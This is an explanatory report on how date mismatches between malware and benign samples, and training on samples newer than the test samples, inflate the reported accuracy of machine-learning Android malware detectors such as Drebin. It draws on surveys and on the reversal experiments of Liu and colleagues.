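# How mismatched sample dates inflate the measured accuracy of machine-learning malware detectors

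## How is a machine-learning malware detector built and scored?

A machine-learning malware detector classifies programs as harmful (malware) or harmless (benign samples, or goodware) by comparing them with examples whose status researchers already know. Researchers train a model on some of these examples, run it on the rest and report how often it was right. Most of the work on sample dates concerns Android apps. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) notes that some studies of Android malware detectors claim 99% accuracy.

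Part of a detector's measured accuracy can come from the dates of the samples rather than from an ability to detect malicious behaviour. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what information about a program the model is given, and how researchers label and divide their samples.

### From an app to a verdict

Most later experiments re-test Drebin, a detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in a paper of the same name. The paper's running example is an app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers.

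An Android app comes as a single package. It holds compiled code and a manifest, a file in which the developer must declare what the app needs from the phone. Drebin reads both without running the app, an approach known as static analysis. From the manifest it collects four kinds of text string:

- the hardware the app asks for, such as the camera;
- the permissions it requests;
- the names of its components (its screens, background services and so on);
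- the system messages it listens for, such as the notice that the phone has finished starting up.

Drebin extracts four more sets of features from the app's code. The first is calls to system functions that Android guards with a permission, and the second is the permissions those calls actually use. The third is calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, such as reading the device's identity number or running an external command. The fourth is every network address in the code.

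Each distinct string is a feature, a measurable property the model can use. The 2014 collection contained roughly 545,000 of them, so Drebin turns every app into a row of that many zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the app has the feature. For the text-message app, the entries for the SEND_SMS permission and telephony hardware are 1, while the entries for DELETE_PACKAGES and nearly all other features are 0.

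A linear support vector machine then does the sorting. During training it looks for the flat boundary that separates the malware rows from the benign rows with the widest possible margin. What comes out is one number per feature, its weight *w*. The verdict on a new app *x* is plain addition over the features *s* that the app contains:

f(x) = Σ w_s, for all s in x

Drebin flags an app as malware if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold *t*. For example, apps in FakeInstaller, a malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or origin), send premium messages. The family's five highest-weighted features were a call to sendSMS (1.12), the SEND_SMS permission (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), a call to sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together they add 3.55 to the sum, and features with negative weights reduce it.

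Those five features make sense as signs of text-message fraud, but the method doesn't require features to make sense. Broadly, a feature gets a positive weight if it appears more often in the malware than in the benign training samples, whatever the reason. Many of Drebin's features are also rather odd things to learn from. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detector on four collections of apps in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, and at least 88.9% of the features in each were component names and network addresses. Developers choose these strings and can change them without changing what the app does.

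Few of the features seem to matter much. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) kept only the 10,000 features with the largest weights, out of more than two million, and got largely the same scores. Researchers still use Drebin's design. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) included Drebin among the five detectors they tested for *Beyond the TESSERACT*, and Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, extract Drebin-style features, alongside other kinds, from 858,859 apps.

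### Where the labels come from

Training needs a label for every sample, and nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of apps by hand. Researchers therefore rely on VirusTotal, a web service that runs a file past more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes the company as simply an aggregator. Users get each scanner's finding and must decide what the number of detections means. Studies usually set a VirusTotal threshold, which is the number of antivirus engines that must flag a file before it is labeled malware.

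Arp and colleagues labelled an app malware if at least two of ten well-known scanners flagged it. They excluded adware, which they placed in a "twilight zone" between malware and benign software. Most later studies count detections from all the engines. Kan and colleagues took their apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of millions of dated Android apps from several app markets. They labelled an app benign if no engine flagged it and malware if four or more did. They left out apps with one to three detections, about 9% of the archive, as "grayware". Kamol and colleagues use the same rule, while Daoudi and colleagues require at least six detections for malware.

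The gap in the middle exists because a low count is weak evidence either way. A file that only one or two engines flag may be a false alarm, as Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *MH-1M*, their collection of 1.3 million apps. The engines' findings also change over time. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 engines re-scan 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year. Individual engines often switched their label for the same file, and quickly reversed more than half of those switches, typically the next day. Yet of the 115 academic papers Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used a single snapshot of the results, and 50 accepted one detection as proof of malware.

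A sample that no antivirus engine flags can still be malware. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built their *AndroTruth* collection from malware that security analysts had described in published reports, and it includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine flagged.

Dropping files with uncertain labels makes the training data cleaner. But Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that researchers must not drop them from the test data, because doing so biases the sample. A detector on a real phone has to classify these apps too. The zero-or-four rule drops them from both training and test data, so scores under that rule measure performance on the clearer cases.

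### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Arp and colleagues set Drebin's threshold so that the detector raised a false alarm on 1% of benign apps. At that setting, it caught 94% of the malware. The following counts come from applying those two rates to their whole collection of 129,013 apps.

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 5,226 | 334 | 5,560 |
| Benign | 1,235 | 122,218 | 123,453 |

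Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 98.8%. A detector that labeled every app benign would still reach 95.7%, because malware is scarce in this collection. Researchers therefore prefer measures that focus on the malware.

- **Recall** is the share of the malware that the detector catches: 5,226 / 5,560 = 0.94.
- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are right: 5,226 / (5,226 + 1,235) = 0.81.
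- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.87. It runs from 0 to 1 and sits nearer the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot hide poor precision behind good recall.

So the same verdicts give 98.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.87. Raising the threshold *t* would trade some recall for precision. Precision also depends on the share of malware in the test. With equal numbers of malware and benign samples, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.99.

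### The random split and what it assumes

Researchers hold back part of their data for testing because a model that had only memorised its training samples would score perfectly on them but be useless on new ones, as scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide explains. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on a random selection of about two thirds of their apps and tested it on the rest. They repeated this ten times with new random splits and averaged the results.

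Cross-validation is a similar procedure. The researcher splits the shuffled collection into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Kan and colleagues treat the two procedures as nearly equivalent and open to the same time-related errors.

Both estimate future performance well if training and test samples are independent draws from the same distribution. This means the apps the detector will be used on must resemble the apps it trained on, in the same mix. Shuffling makes this roughly true inside the experiment, but it may not hold outside. The Drebin collection runs from August 2010 to October 2012, and after a shuffle each part contains apps from across those 26 months. The test results are therefore good evidence of how Drebin handles other apps from that period, but much weaker evidence of how it handles apps written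 after October 2012.

Concept drift is change over time in the programs a detector must classify, which makes old training data less representative of new samples. Android gains and loses system functions, developers rename their components, and new malware families replace old ones. Arp and colleagues approximated the effect of a new family by removing all samples of one family at a time from the training data. Drebin then had difficulty detecting the removed family. Putting ten samples back raised average detection by more than 25%, since members of a family are often the same repackaged app with slight changes.

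Drift degrades a trained model more than it degrades the method used to build it. Daoudi and colleagues trained a separate Drebin model for each year from 2017 to 2019 and tested each one on other apps from the same year. The F1 scores were 0.928, 0.925 and 0.979, even though Drebin's original samples ended in 2012. These scores don't show how well the 2017 model would have done on apps from 2019.

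### Three gaps in time

Dates can come between samples in three different ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

If a researcher pairs malware from 2012 with benign apps from 2019, the two groups differ in age as well as in harmfulness, and a model can separate them by age alone. This date mismatch between classes is a flaw in the dataset, because on a real phone new malware arrives alongside new benign apps, so age doesn't distinguish them.

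Even when the malware and benign apps cover the same dates, the way the researcher splits them can make the score unrealistic. Suppose both run evenly from 2014 to 2018, and the researcher shuffles them before dividing them into training and test sets. A model tested on an app from 2015 will then have trained on apps from 2016, 2017 and 2018, which would have been impossible in 2015. Arp, Quiring and colleagues call this temporal snooping.

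Training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 to 2018 also puts years between the samples, but this gap is appropriate because every detector in use is trained on past apps and applied to later ones. Scores usually fall in such a test because of concept drift, and the lower score is a more realistic estimate of the accuracy a user would get.

The rest of this report is about two flaws that can each raise a detector's score without improving the detector: date mismatch between classes and training on later samples. The literature does not name them consistently. Liu and colleagues use "temporal inconsistency" for malware and benign samples from different periods, while Kan and colleagues also apply "temporally inconsistent" to training on later samples. The flaws can occur together, as when a researcher shuffles old malware with new benign apps. If the researcher then puts the malware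 in date order but still takes the benign apps from other years, only the second flaw is fixed.

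## How do malware and benign samples come to have different dates, and how often?

Researchers usually get their malware and benign apps from different places. Arp, Quiring and colleagues note that only a few public sources offer suitable Android samples, so many studies reuse malware that another group collected and published years earlier. Anyone can download thousands of benign apps from an app store. The malware then dates from the original collection, while the benign apps date from about the time of the study. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why the malware was older than the benign apps in the mismatched studies they found.

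### Old collections and new downloads

*On building machine learning pipelines for Android malware detection* (Mehrabi Koushki, AbuAlhaol and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 highly cited papers from 2011 to 2021 and listed the malware collections they used. The most common was the Android Malware Genome Project, which appears in 16 of the papers. It has 1,260 samples and was last updated in 2012, but two of those 16 papers came out in 2019.

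Other popular malware collections are also old. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) lists the period each one covers: 2010–2011 for Genome, 2010–2012 for Drebin's malware and 2010–2016 for AMD (24,553 samples). None of the three includes a date for each sample, so researchers who want to match benign apps to the malware by month have to find the dates elsewhere.

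VirusShare, a large malware repository, is a partial exception because it has kept adding samples. Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection*, downloaded a VirusShare set of Android malware released in 2020. Whether a study's VirusShare malware is out of date therefore depends on which part of the repository the study uses.

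Genome and AMD contain no benign apps, so anyone who trains a detector on them has to add some. Drebin's public files include extracted features for all 123,453 benign apps, but app packages only for the malware. The features are enough to re-run Drebin, but a researcher who wants to try a new kind of feature needs the packages, and so has to look for other benign apps.

The malware and benign apps in the original Drebin collection seem to match reasonably well in date. *Fast & Furious* (2022), a study that treats malware detection as a continuous stream of samples, counts more than 40,000 of Drebin's benign apps and 1,750 of its malware samples in the same month, a little under a third of each class. The dates become mismatched when later studies keep the malware and replace the benign apps.

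Researchers usually replace the benign samples with fresh downloads. Mehrabi Koushki and colleagues found that the most popular way to get benign samples was to scrape Google Play or another app store. Molina-Coronado and colleagues examined ten influential detectors published between 2014 and 2019. At least seven of them combined Google Play apps with malware from Genome, Drebin or VirusShare. One 2016 detector, BasicBlocks, used 52,000 Google Play apps and Genome's 1,260 malware samples.

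A pairing like this makes a date mismatch likely but not certain. The researchers may have downloaded their benign apps years before they published. App stores also carry apps that nobody has updated for a long time, so a download from 2016 can include software from 2012.

Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing both classes from AndroZoo, which records a date and a VirusTotal detection count for each app. Molina-Coronado and colleagues did this for their own tests, taking 100 malware samples, 100 benign apps and 100 borderline apps for every month from January 2012 to December 2019. Only one of the 42 papers in Mehrabi Koushki and colleagues' review used AndroZoo, although many of the others came out before its creators described it in 2016.

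Newer malware collections can lead to the same mismatch. MalRadar and AndroOBFS, both released in 2022, also contain no benign apps, according to Chow and colleagues' list of datasets. Their malware is more recent (up to 2021 and 2020 respectively), but the date gap will grow, as it did with Genome, if researchers keep pairing that malware with newly downloaded benign apps.

### Six studies with known dates

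Liu and colleagues had earlier reviewed 132 papers on machine-learning defences against Android malware. Most didn't state the period their samples came from. Among those that did, Liu and colleagues found six whose malware and benign apps came from different periods. Three of these introduced the detectors MalDozer (2018), DeepRefiner (2018) and DroidDeep (2020). The other three were by Su and colleagues (2016), Khoda and colleagues (2019) and Fan and colleagues (2020).

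| Study | Malware from | Benign apps from | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalDozer | 2011–2017 | 2017 | F1 0.96 |
| DeepRefiner | before 2015 | 2016 | accuracy 0.977 |
| Su and colleagues | 2011–2016 | 2016 | accuracy 0.995, F1 0.975 |
| Khoda and colleagues | 2010–2016 | 2019 | accuracy 0.987, F1 0.985 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2010–2017 | 2019–2020 | precision 0.996, F1 0.977 |
| DroidDeep | 2011–2017 | 2020 | accuracy 0.995 |

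All six took their benign apps from Google Play, and five of the six took malware from both Drebin and Genome. DeepRefiner used VirusShare.

The gap varies a lot between studies. In MalDozer and in the study by Su and colleagues, the newest malware is from the same year as the benign apps, so the classes overlap slightly. In DroidDeep, two full calendar years separate the classes. The date ranges also don't show where most of the samples fall. With Drebin and Genome among the sources, a malware set labelled 2011–2017 could quite possibly consist mostly of samples from 2012.

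The date gap in Khoda and colleagues' study may be wider than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues date the study's malware to 2010–2016 but name only Drebin and Genome as its sources. Molina-Coronado and colleagues date everything in those two collections to 2012 or earlier. If the study's newest malware is from 2012, it is about seven years older than the benign apps, rather than three.

Detectors that partly recognised age would be expected to produce scores like these, but so would good detectors. High scores are also common in this field, where 33 of the 132 reviewed papers reported an accuracy or F1 as high as 0.99. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the dates and keeps the detector the same, which Liu and colleagues later ran.

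### What the surveys counted

Nobody knows what share of studies have mismatched dates. The six in the table are a minimum, because readers can't check a paper that doesn't state its dates. Several reviews have quantified poor experimental design, but each counted something different.

Liu and colleagues also report that 29 of 30 studies published between 2014 and 2020 lacked a realistic experimental design. They took these 30 studies from a survey of deep-learning detectors by Qiu and colleagues (2020), not from their own review of 132 papers. "Realistic" seems to cover more than dates, since the faults Liu and colleagues discuss include an inflated share of malware and a failure to allow for concept drift. So 29 of 30 is not the rate of date mismatch between classes.

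Chow and colleagues counted datasets instead of studies. They began with papers that cite Genome or Drebin and kept those from four leading security conferences. To these they added the top 100 Google Scholar results for "Android malware detection" in July 2025, and then followed the citations of every dataset they came across. In total they went through 527 papers and found 42 datasets. They judged each dataset on five points, which correspond to their own recommendations:

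- whether its creators considered which type of timestamp they were using to choose samples;
- whether they tested detectors on more than one division of the data by time;
- whether the apps came from a single market or source;
- whether they labelled an app malware at two VirusTotal detections;
- whether the dataset was large enough to be statistically representative.

On the first point, 33 of the 42 datasets were built without considering the type of timestamp. The type matters because one app can have several dates, such as the day its developer last changed the code, the day a store published it and the day VirusTotal first received it. But such a dataset can still have malware and benign apps from the same years.

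Dataset creators tested on more than one time split for only 7 of the 42 datasets. Chow and colleagues did not accept a single test in date order as enough, so the other 35 include some datasets whose training samples did predate their test samples.

Of the 42 datasets, 40 broke three or more of the recommendations. The exceptions were the datasets of TESSERACT and of Transcendent, a 2022 study of concept drift. A dataset could break three recommendations without any fault in its dates, for example by mixing app markets, requiring four detections to label an app as malware and having too few samples. The figure is good evidence that researchers seldom build datasets the way Chow and colleagues recommend, but rather weak evidence of how often dates inflate a score.

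Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the same four conferences, but only six were about malware detection. The rest covered subjects such as network intrusion and website fingerprinting. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the 30 papers and data snooping in 73%.

Both categories are broad. Sampling bias means that the data don't represent the real problem well. It includes date mismatch between classes, but also, for example, taking malware and benign apps from different markets. Data snooping means training with information that would not be available in practice, such as later samples. It also includes computing a normalisation factor over the whole dataset before splitting it, which has nothing to do with dates. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of how many malware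 studies train on later samples.

In the opinion of Muzaffar and colleagues, who surveyed the field before re-implementing 18 earlier detectors, averaging over random splits, as in cross-validation, is the most common way to compare models in the Android malware literature. They did the same. Their 62,000 benign apps came from 2019–2021 and much of their malware from 2020, so the classes were close in age, but ten-fold cross-validation still let a model train on apps newer than those it was tested on. The time gaps were short because the data covered only about three years.

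*EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, finds that most earlier Windows evaluations also ignore the dates of their data. Even studies with several years of samples typically report one combined result for the whole period.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The old collections still dominate the literature as a whole. The 2025 survey *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* counts 39 papers that used Drebin, 20 that used VirusShare, 14 that used AndroZoo and 12 that used Genome. These totals include older papers, so they are weak evidence of what researchers choose now. The survey describes later work as moving towards AndroZoo and CICMalDroid 2020, a collection with both malware and benign apps.

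*Comparison of Multiple Classifiers for Android Malware Detection* (2026) reports that the apps in CICMalDroid 2020 were collected between December 2017 and December 2018. That paper and at least two others from 2026 still use the dataset. *Empirical Evaluation of SMOTE in Android Malware Detection with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the data's "recent nature" as one reason for choosing it. *ShielDroid* (2026), which appeared in August, calls the samples recent compared with other public datasets, though they were about eight years old by then.

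Some of the malware may be even older, because one of the sources for CICMalDroid 2020 was AMD, whose samples go back to 2010. "2017 to 2018" is therefore when the creators collected the apps, some of which may have been written earlier. All three papers give a single period for the whole collection, so a reader can't tell whether the 1,795 benign apps are the same age as the malware.

Other recent work is more careful about dates. Kamol and colleagues drew their apps from AndroZoo for each year from 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which the archive had too few valid entries. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which tests a privacy-preserving Android detector, breaks down both its malware and its benign apps by quarter. It trains on 16,713 malware and 22,279 benign apps and tests on later ones.

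For Windows, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) sets out a test plan that dates each file by the week VirusTotal first received it and places every training file before every test file. The plan also includes one random split of the same files, to measure how much shuffling raises the score.

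## How does a date difference between malware and benign samples raise the score?

Many harmless features of a program depend on when its developer built it. Android adds and removes system functions, advertising companies release new app components, and developers change their apps accordingly. If the malware in a dataset is older than the benign samples, such features are common in one class and rare in the other, and a model can use them to tell the classes apart. It then scores well on that dataset without having learned much about malicious behaviour.

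### One harmless feature

Suppose Android gains a new function for drawing menus in 2015. No app from 2012 calls it, but 80% of both malicious and benign apps from 2019 do. A researcher trains a detector on malware from 2012 and benign apps from 2019, then tests it on 1,000 other apps from each group.

The detector can label an app benign if it calls the menu function and malware if it doesn't. None of the malware samples calls the function, so this rule labels all 1,000 correctly. It also labels 800 of the benign apps correctly and the other 200 as malware. The rule is therefore correct for 1,800 of the 2,000 apps, or 90%, even though the function has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful.

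The same rule is much less accurate on test data with other dates. If all 2,000 apps are from 2019, then 800 of the malware samples call the function too, and the rule labels them benign. It classifies 800 benign apps and 200 malware samples correctly, for an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. If the malware is from 2019 and the benign apps are from 2012, the rule catches 200 malware samples and wrongly flags every benign app, so its accuracy is 10%.

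| Test malware from | Test benign apps from | Malware judged correctly | Benign apps judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2019 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 2012 | 2012 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2019 | 2012 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

A short formula covers all four rows. Let p_M be the share of the test malware that has the feature and p_B the share of the benign test apps that has it. With equal numbers in each class,

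accuracy = ½(1 − p_M) + ½p_B = ½ + ½(p_B − p_M)

The rule's accuracy depends only on how much more common the feature is in the benign apps than in the malware. A partial date mismatch still raises accuracy, but by less. If half of the malware were from 2012 and half from 2019, and all of the benign apps were from 2019, p_M would be 0.4 and the rule would be 70% accurate.

Several such features together can produce a nearly perfect score. Suppose there are three, each absent from old apps and present in 80% of new ones, independently of the others. The detector labels an app benign if it has at least one of them. A new app lacks all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the detector misclassifies 8 of the 1,000 new benign apps and none of the old malware, for an accuracy of 99.6%. If the malware is new and the benign apps are old, accuracy is 0.4%. If both have the same dates, it is still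 50%.

Real features are correlated. An app that calls one recent function probably calls others, because its developer built it for a recent version of Android. Each extra feature therefore adds less evidence of the app's age than this calculation suggests. But Drebin has hundreds of thousands of features to choose from and adds up their weights, so many weak signs of age can together outweigh a few strong signs of malicious behavior.

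### The direction of the mismatch

A detector trained on old malware and new benign apps learns to treat signs of newness as evidence that an app is harmless, and one trained on new malware and old benign apps learns the opposite. Either association raises the score only if the test data have the same mismatch. If the malware and benign test samples have the same dates, the association doesn't help, and if the mismatch is reversed, it makes the detector misclassify samples it would otherwise get right.

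On a real phone, both classes are new, as in the second row of the table. A detector that had learned the menu rule from old malware and new benign apps would miss 80% of the malware there, because most new malware resembles new benign apps on that feature. With all three features, it would miss 99.2%. It would also raise few false alarms, so a user might not notice that anything was wrong.

Cross-validation can't reveal this problem. It shuffles the whole collection before dividing it into ten parts, so each part contains malware from 2012 and benign apps from 2019 in about the same proportions. The rule the detector learns from nine parts therefore also holds in the tenth. All ten scores are close to 90%, which makes the result look reliable. A larger collection would only give a more precise estimate of the same inflated figure.

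The menu rule also works on new samples from the same collection, so the model hasn't just memorised its training samples. Setting aside a final test set doesn't correct the inflated score if the samples in it come from the same two sources.

Putting only the malware in date order is not enough either. In the original *TESSERACT* paper, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) describe a test in which the test malware is newer than the training malware, but the benign apps come from a different period. They warn that a classifier may then learn to distinguish the periods, for example by recognising system functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. Drebin scored higher in their version of this test than it did with both classes in date order.

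### The same malware with different benign apps

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by changing the sample dates while keeping the detector the same. They took 165,000 apps from AndroZoo, covering 2010 to 2020, of which 33,000 were malware (3,000 for each year) and 132,000 were benign. They then rebuilt three detectors.

- Drebin, with its eight sets of features and its linear support vector machine.
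- XMal, a neural network that uses only 154 features: 94 system calls and 60 permissions.
- The approach of Fan and colleagues, whose 2020 study is one of the six with mismatched dates. It trains several standard models and explains their verdicts with a separate method.

The main experiment used ten-fold cross-validation on five datasets, each with as many benign apps as malware samples. The table below shows Drebin's results, and its last column converts accuracy into wrong verdicts.

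| Malware from | Benign apps from | Samples per class | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Errors per 10,000 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 33,000 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 761 |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 9,000 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.921 | 737 |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 9,000 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 465 |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 9,000 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.988 | 89 |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 9,000 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 73 |

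Drebin's accuracy was between 0.924 and 0.954 when the malware and benign samples had matching dates, and 0.991 or 0.993 when they didn't. That rise of four to seven percentage points means roughly five to ten times fewer errors (89 instead of 465 at the low end, 73 instead of 761 at the high end).

The four smaller datasets combine each of two groups of malware with benign apps from each of two periods. The two matched datasets average 601 errors per 10,000 apps, and the two mismatched ones average 81. Apps from some years may be easier to classify, since Drebin made fewer errors on the matched apps from 2010–2012 than on those from 2018–2020. But that alone wouldn't explain the gap, because old malware, new malware, old benign apps and new benign apps each appear once in a matched dataset and once in a mismatched one. If the effect of one class's date didn't depend on the date of the other,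 the two averages would be about the same.

The score rose whether the malware or the benign samples were older, because cross-validation gives the test data the same date mismatch as the training data. Liu and colleagues report a similar effect for XMal and for Fan and colleagues' approach.

### Reversing the dates

In cross-validation, the date mismatch always runs in the same direction in the training and test data, so Liu and colleagues also tested Drebin on data where it was reversed. The best model trained on old malware and new benign apps was about 99% accurate in cross-validation but 14% accurate on new malware and old benign apps. The model trained on new malware and old benign apps was 10% accurate on old malware and new benign apps.

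| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Malware caught | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware, new benign apps | New malware, old benign apps | 0.142 | 4.9% | 77% |
| New malware, old benign apps | Old malware, new benign apps | 0.097 | 3.5% | 84% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall because the classes are equal in size. Both models missed nearly all the malware and flagged most of the benign apps. Reversing every verdict of the second model would have given 90% accuracy.

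Scores this far below 50% are strong evidence that the models had learned to classify apps by age. Concept drift also has some effect in this test, because the test apps are at least five years older or newer than the training apps of the same class. But drift alone should only pull accuracy down towards 50%, as the features the model had learned stopped distinguishing malware from benign apps. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten must be relying on features that still separate the classes very well but indicate the wrong class.

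It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to the reversal and how much to drift. One could find out by training on malware and benign apps from 2018–2020 and testing on malware and benign apps from 2010–2012, which would keep the same gap in years but remove the reversal. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The features behind the verdicts

Liu and colleagues could not tell from the scores which features revealed an app's date, so they calculated how much each feature contributed to each verdict. This is easy for Drebin because its verdict is a sum, and a feature's importance in an app is the amount it adds to that sum. They averaged these contributions over all the test apps and also counted how often each feature ranked among an app's ten or twenty most important.

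They then used Google's developer documentation to identify two kinds of date-specific feature. Added features entered Android at a known version, so apps from before that version can't contain them. Withdrawn features are those Android later removed or deprecated. A deprecated function still works, but Google advises developers against using it, so it becomes rarer in new apps without disappearing.

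The table gives the average importance of five date-specific features in the two mismatched datasets. A positive number means the feature pushed apps of that class towards the correct verdict, and a negative number means it pushed them towards the wrong one.

| Feature | Change in Android | New malware | Old benign apps | Old malware | New benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ads component | added 2013 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
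| Permission to read external storage | added 2012 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| getDeviceId call | deprecated 2017 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| HttpPost call | withdrawn 2015 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| GET_TASKS permission | withdrawn 2014 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The first two number columns are for the dataset with new malware and old benign apps, and the last two are for the dataset with old malware and new benign apps.

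The Google ads component is a screen that an app uses to show advertisements. It became part of Google's standard services for Android in October 2013, so apps from 2010–2012 are very unlikely to have it. It was one of Drebin's strongest signs that an app was harmless in the dataset with new benign apps, but a sign of malware in the dataset with new malware. The component does the same thing in both datasets, and only the apps' dates differed. It plays the same role as the menu function in the worked example.

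The getDeviceId call, which reads a phone's identity number, flips in the opposite direction. It counted towards malware when the malware was old and, rather weakly, towards benign when the benign apps were old. This case is more worrying for anyone who checks a detector by reading its explanations, because Drebin's designers considered the call suspicious from the start. An analyst who saw it near the top of the list would probably conclude that the detector was working as intended. But the call got part of its weight because Google had since told developers to stop using it.

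### How the reasons changed with the benign apps

A few striking features could be exceptions, so the next table shows how common date-specific features were overall. It gives the share of test apps whose ten most important features for Drebin's verdict included at least one that had been added or withdrawn.

| Dataset | Malware: added | Malware: withdrawn | Benign: added | Benign: withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
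| New malware, new benign apps | 14% | 90% | 11% | 37% |
| New malware, old benign apps | 93% | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| Old malware, old benign apps | 48% | 35% | 67% | 16% |
| Old malware, new benign apps | 18% | 84% | 90% | 25% |

The first two rows use the same malware, from 2018–2020. When the benign apps were equally new, added features were among the top ten for only 14% of the malware. When Liu and colleagues swapped in benign apps from 2010–2012, the figure rose to 93%, so the features the detector used to flag the malware depended heavily on which benign apps it was paired with. The last two rows use malware from 2010–2012, and the corresponding swap raised the figure for withdrawn features from 35% to 84%.

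In the first row, withdrawn features were among the top ten for 90% of the new malware even though the dates matched. Malware authors may well keep using old functions after other developers have stopped, which would make a withdrawn function a real, if indirect, sign of malware. A detector's use of a withdrawn feature therefore does not prove a date mismatch. The change in this percentage between datasets with the same malware is much better evidence.

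Drebin classified apps for the same reasons in the reversal test. For the model trained on new malware and old benign apps, an added feature was among the top ten features for 88% of the apps classified as malware and 12% of those classified as benign. By then, about 96% of its malware classifications were wrong.

### Wider gaps and smaller feature sets

If the date difference raises the score, a wider gap should raise it more. In the worked example, every ten-point increase in the share of benign apps that call the new menu function adds five points to the accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested this prediction by pairing malware from 2010 with benign apps from a single year, for each year from 2010 to 2020.

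As the date gap between malware and benign samples widened, accuracy and F1 tended to rise for all three detectors, and so did the share of benign apps with an added feature among their top ten. The rise was gradual, which fits the way Android apps pick up new features a few at a time. The main result is therefore also unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of the apps from 2018–2020.

They repeated this with three mixes of malware and benign apps: equal numbers, four malware samples per benign app, and four benign apps per malware sample. At every date gap, the F1 score was highest in the mix with the most malware, because a larger share of malware raises precision. But wider gaps tended to raise the score in all three mixes, so the effect of dates doesn't depend on having equal numbers of malware and benign apps.

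Giving the model fewer features does not necessarily avoid the problem. XMal and the rebuilt models of Fan and colleagues all used the same 154 permissions and system calls, which seem less likely to contain accidental signs of age than Drebin's many component names and network addresses. With malware from 2010–2012 and benign apps from 2018–2020, their scores were still close to Drebin's.

| Detector | Accuracy | Malware: added | Malware: withdrawn | Benign: added | Benign: withdrawn |
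|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.993 | 18% | 84% | 90% | 25% |
| XMal | 0.982 | 1% | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| Neural network, 154 features | 0.986 | 1% | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Random forest, 154 features | 0.987 | 1% | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Support vector machine, 154 features | 0.981 | 2% | 77% | 83% | 78% |

The explanations are less consistent than the accuracies. In every model, added features were important for most of the new benign apps and hardly any of the old malware, as expected. Withdrawn features clearly separated the classes only in Drebin. In the other four models, they ranked about equally high for malware and benign apps, so these figures don't support the claim that the smaller models used withdrawn features as signs of malware.

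The way the explanations work may account for some of this. XMal has an attention layer, which gives each feature a score e and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

These weights measure how much a feature matters, but not whether it makes a verdict of malware or benign more likely. Liu and colleagues applied LIME to Fan and colleagues' models. LIME approximates a complicated model near one app with a simple weighted sum. In Drebin, a feature that an app lacks always contributes zero. The other two methods can give weight to a missing feature, so the absence of an old function could rank highly as a reason for calling a new app benign. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and suggest instead that the periods differ in much more than the features they had listed.

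When Drebin was trained on malware from 2010 and benign apps from 2020, three of the ten most important features for benign apps were ones that Google's documentation marks as added. The other seven were not, but they too became important only when the benign apps were recent. Deleting every feature that the documentation marks as added or withdrawn would therefore still leave many features that reveal an app's age.

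### Signs of age that no list contains

File size is probably one of the features that a detector can use to tell older apps from newer ones. For *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) collected Google Play apps from 2011 to 2023, with equal numbers of malware and benign apps for each year, and grouped them into overlapping four-year periods. Between the earliest and latest periods, the average benign app grew from 5.3 MB to 30.9 MB, and the average malware sample from 6.4 MB to 25.4 MB.

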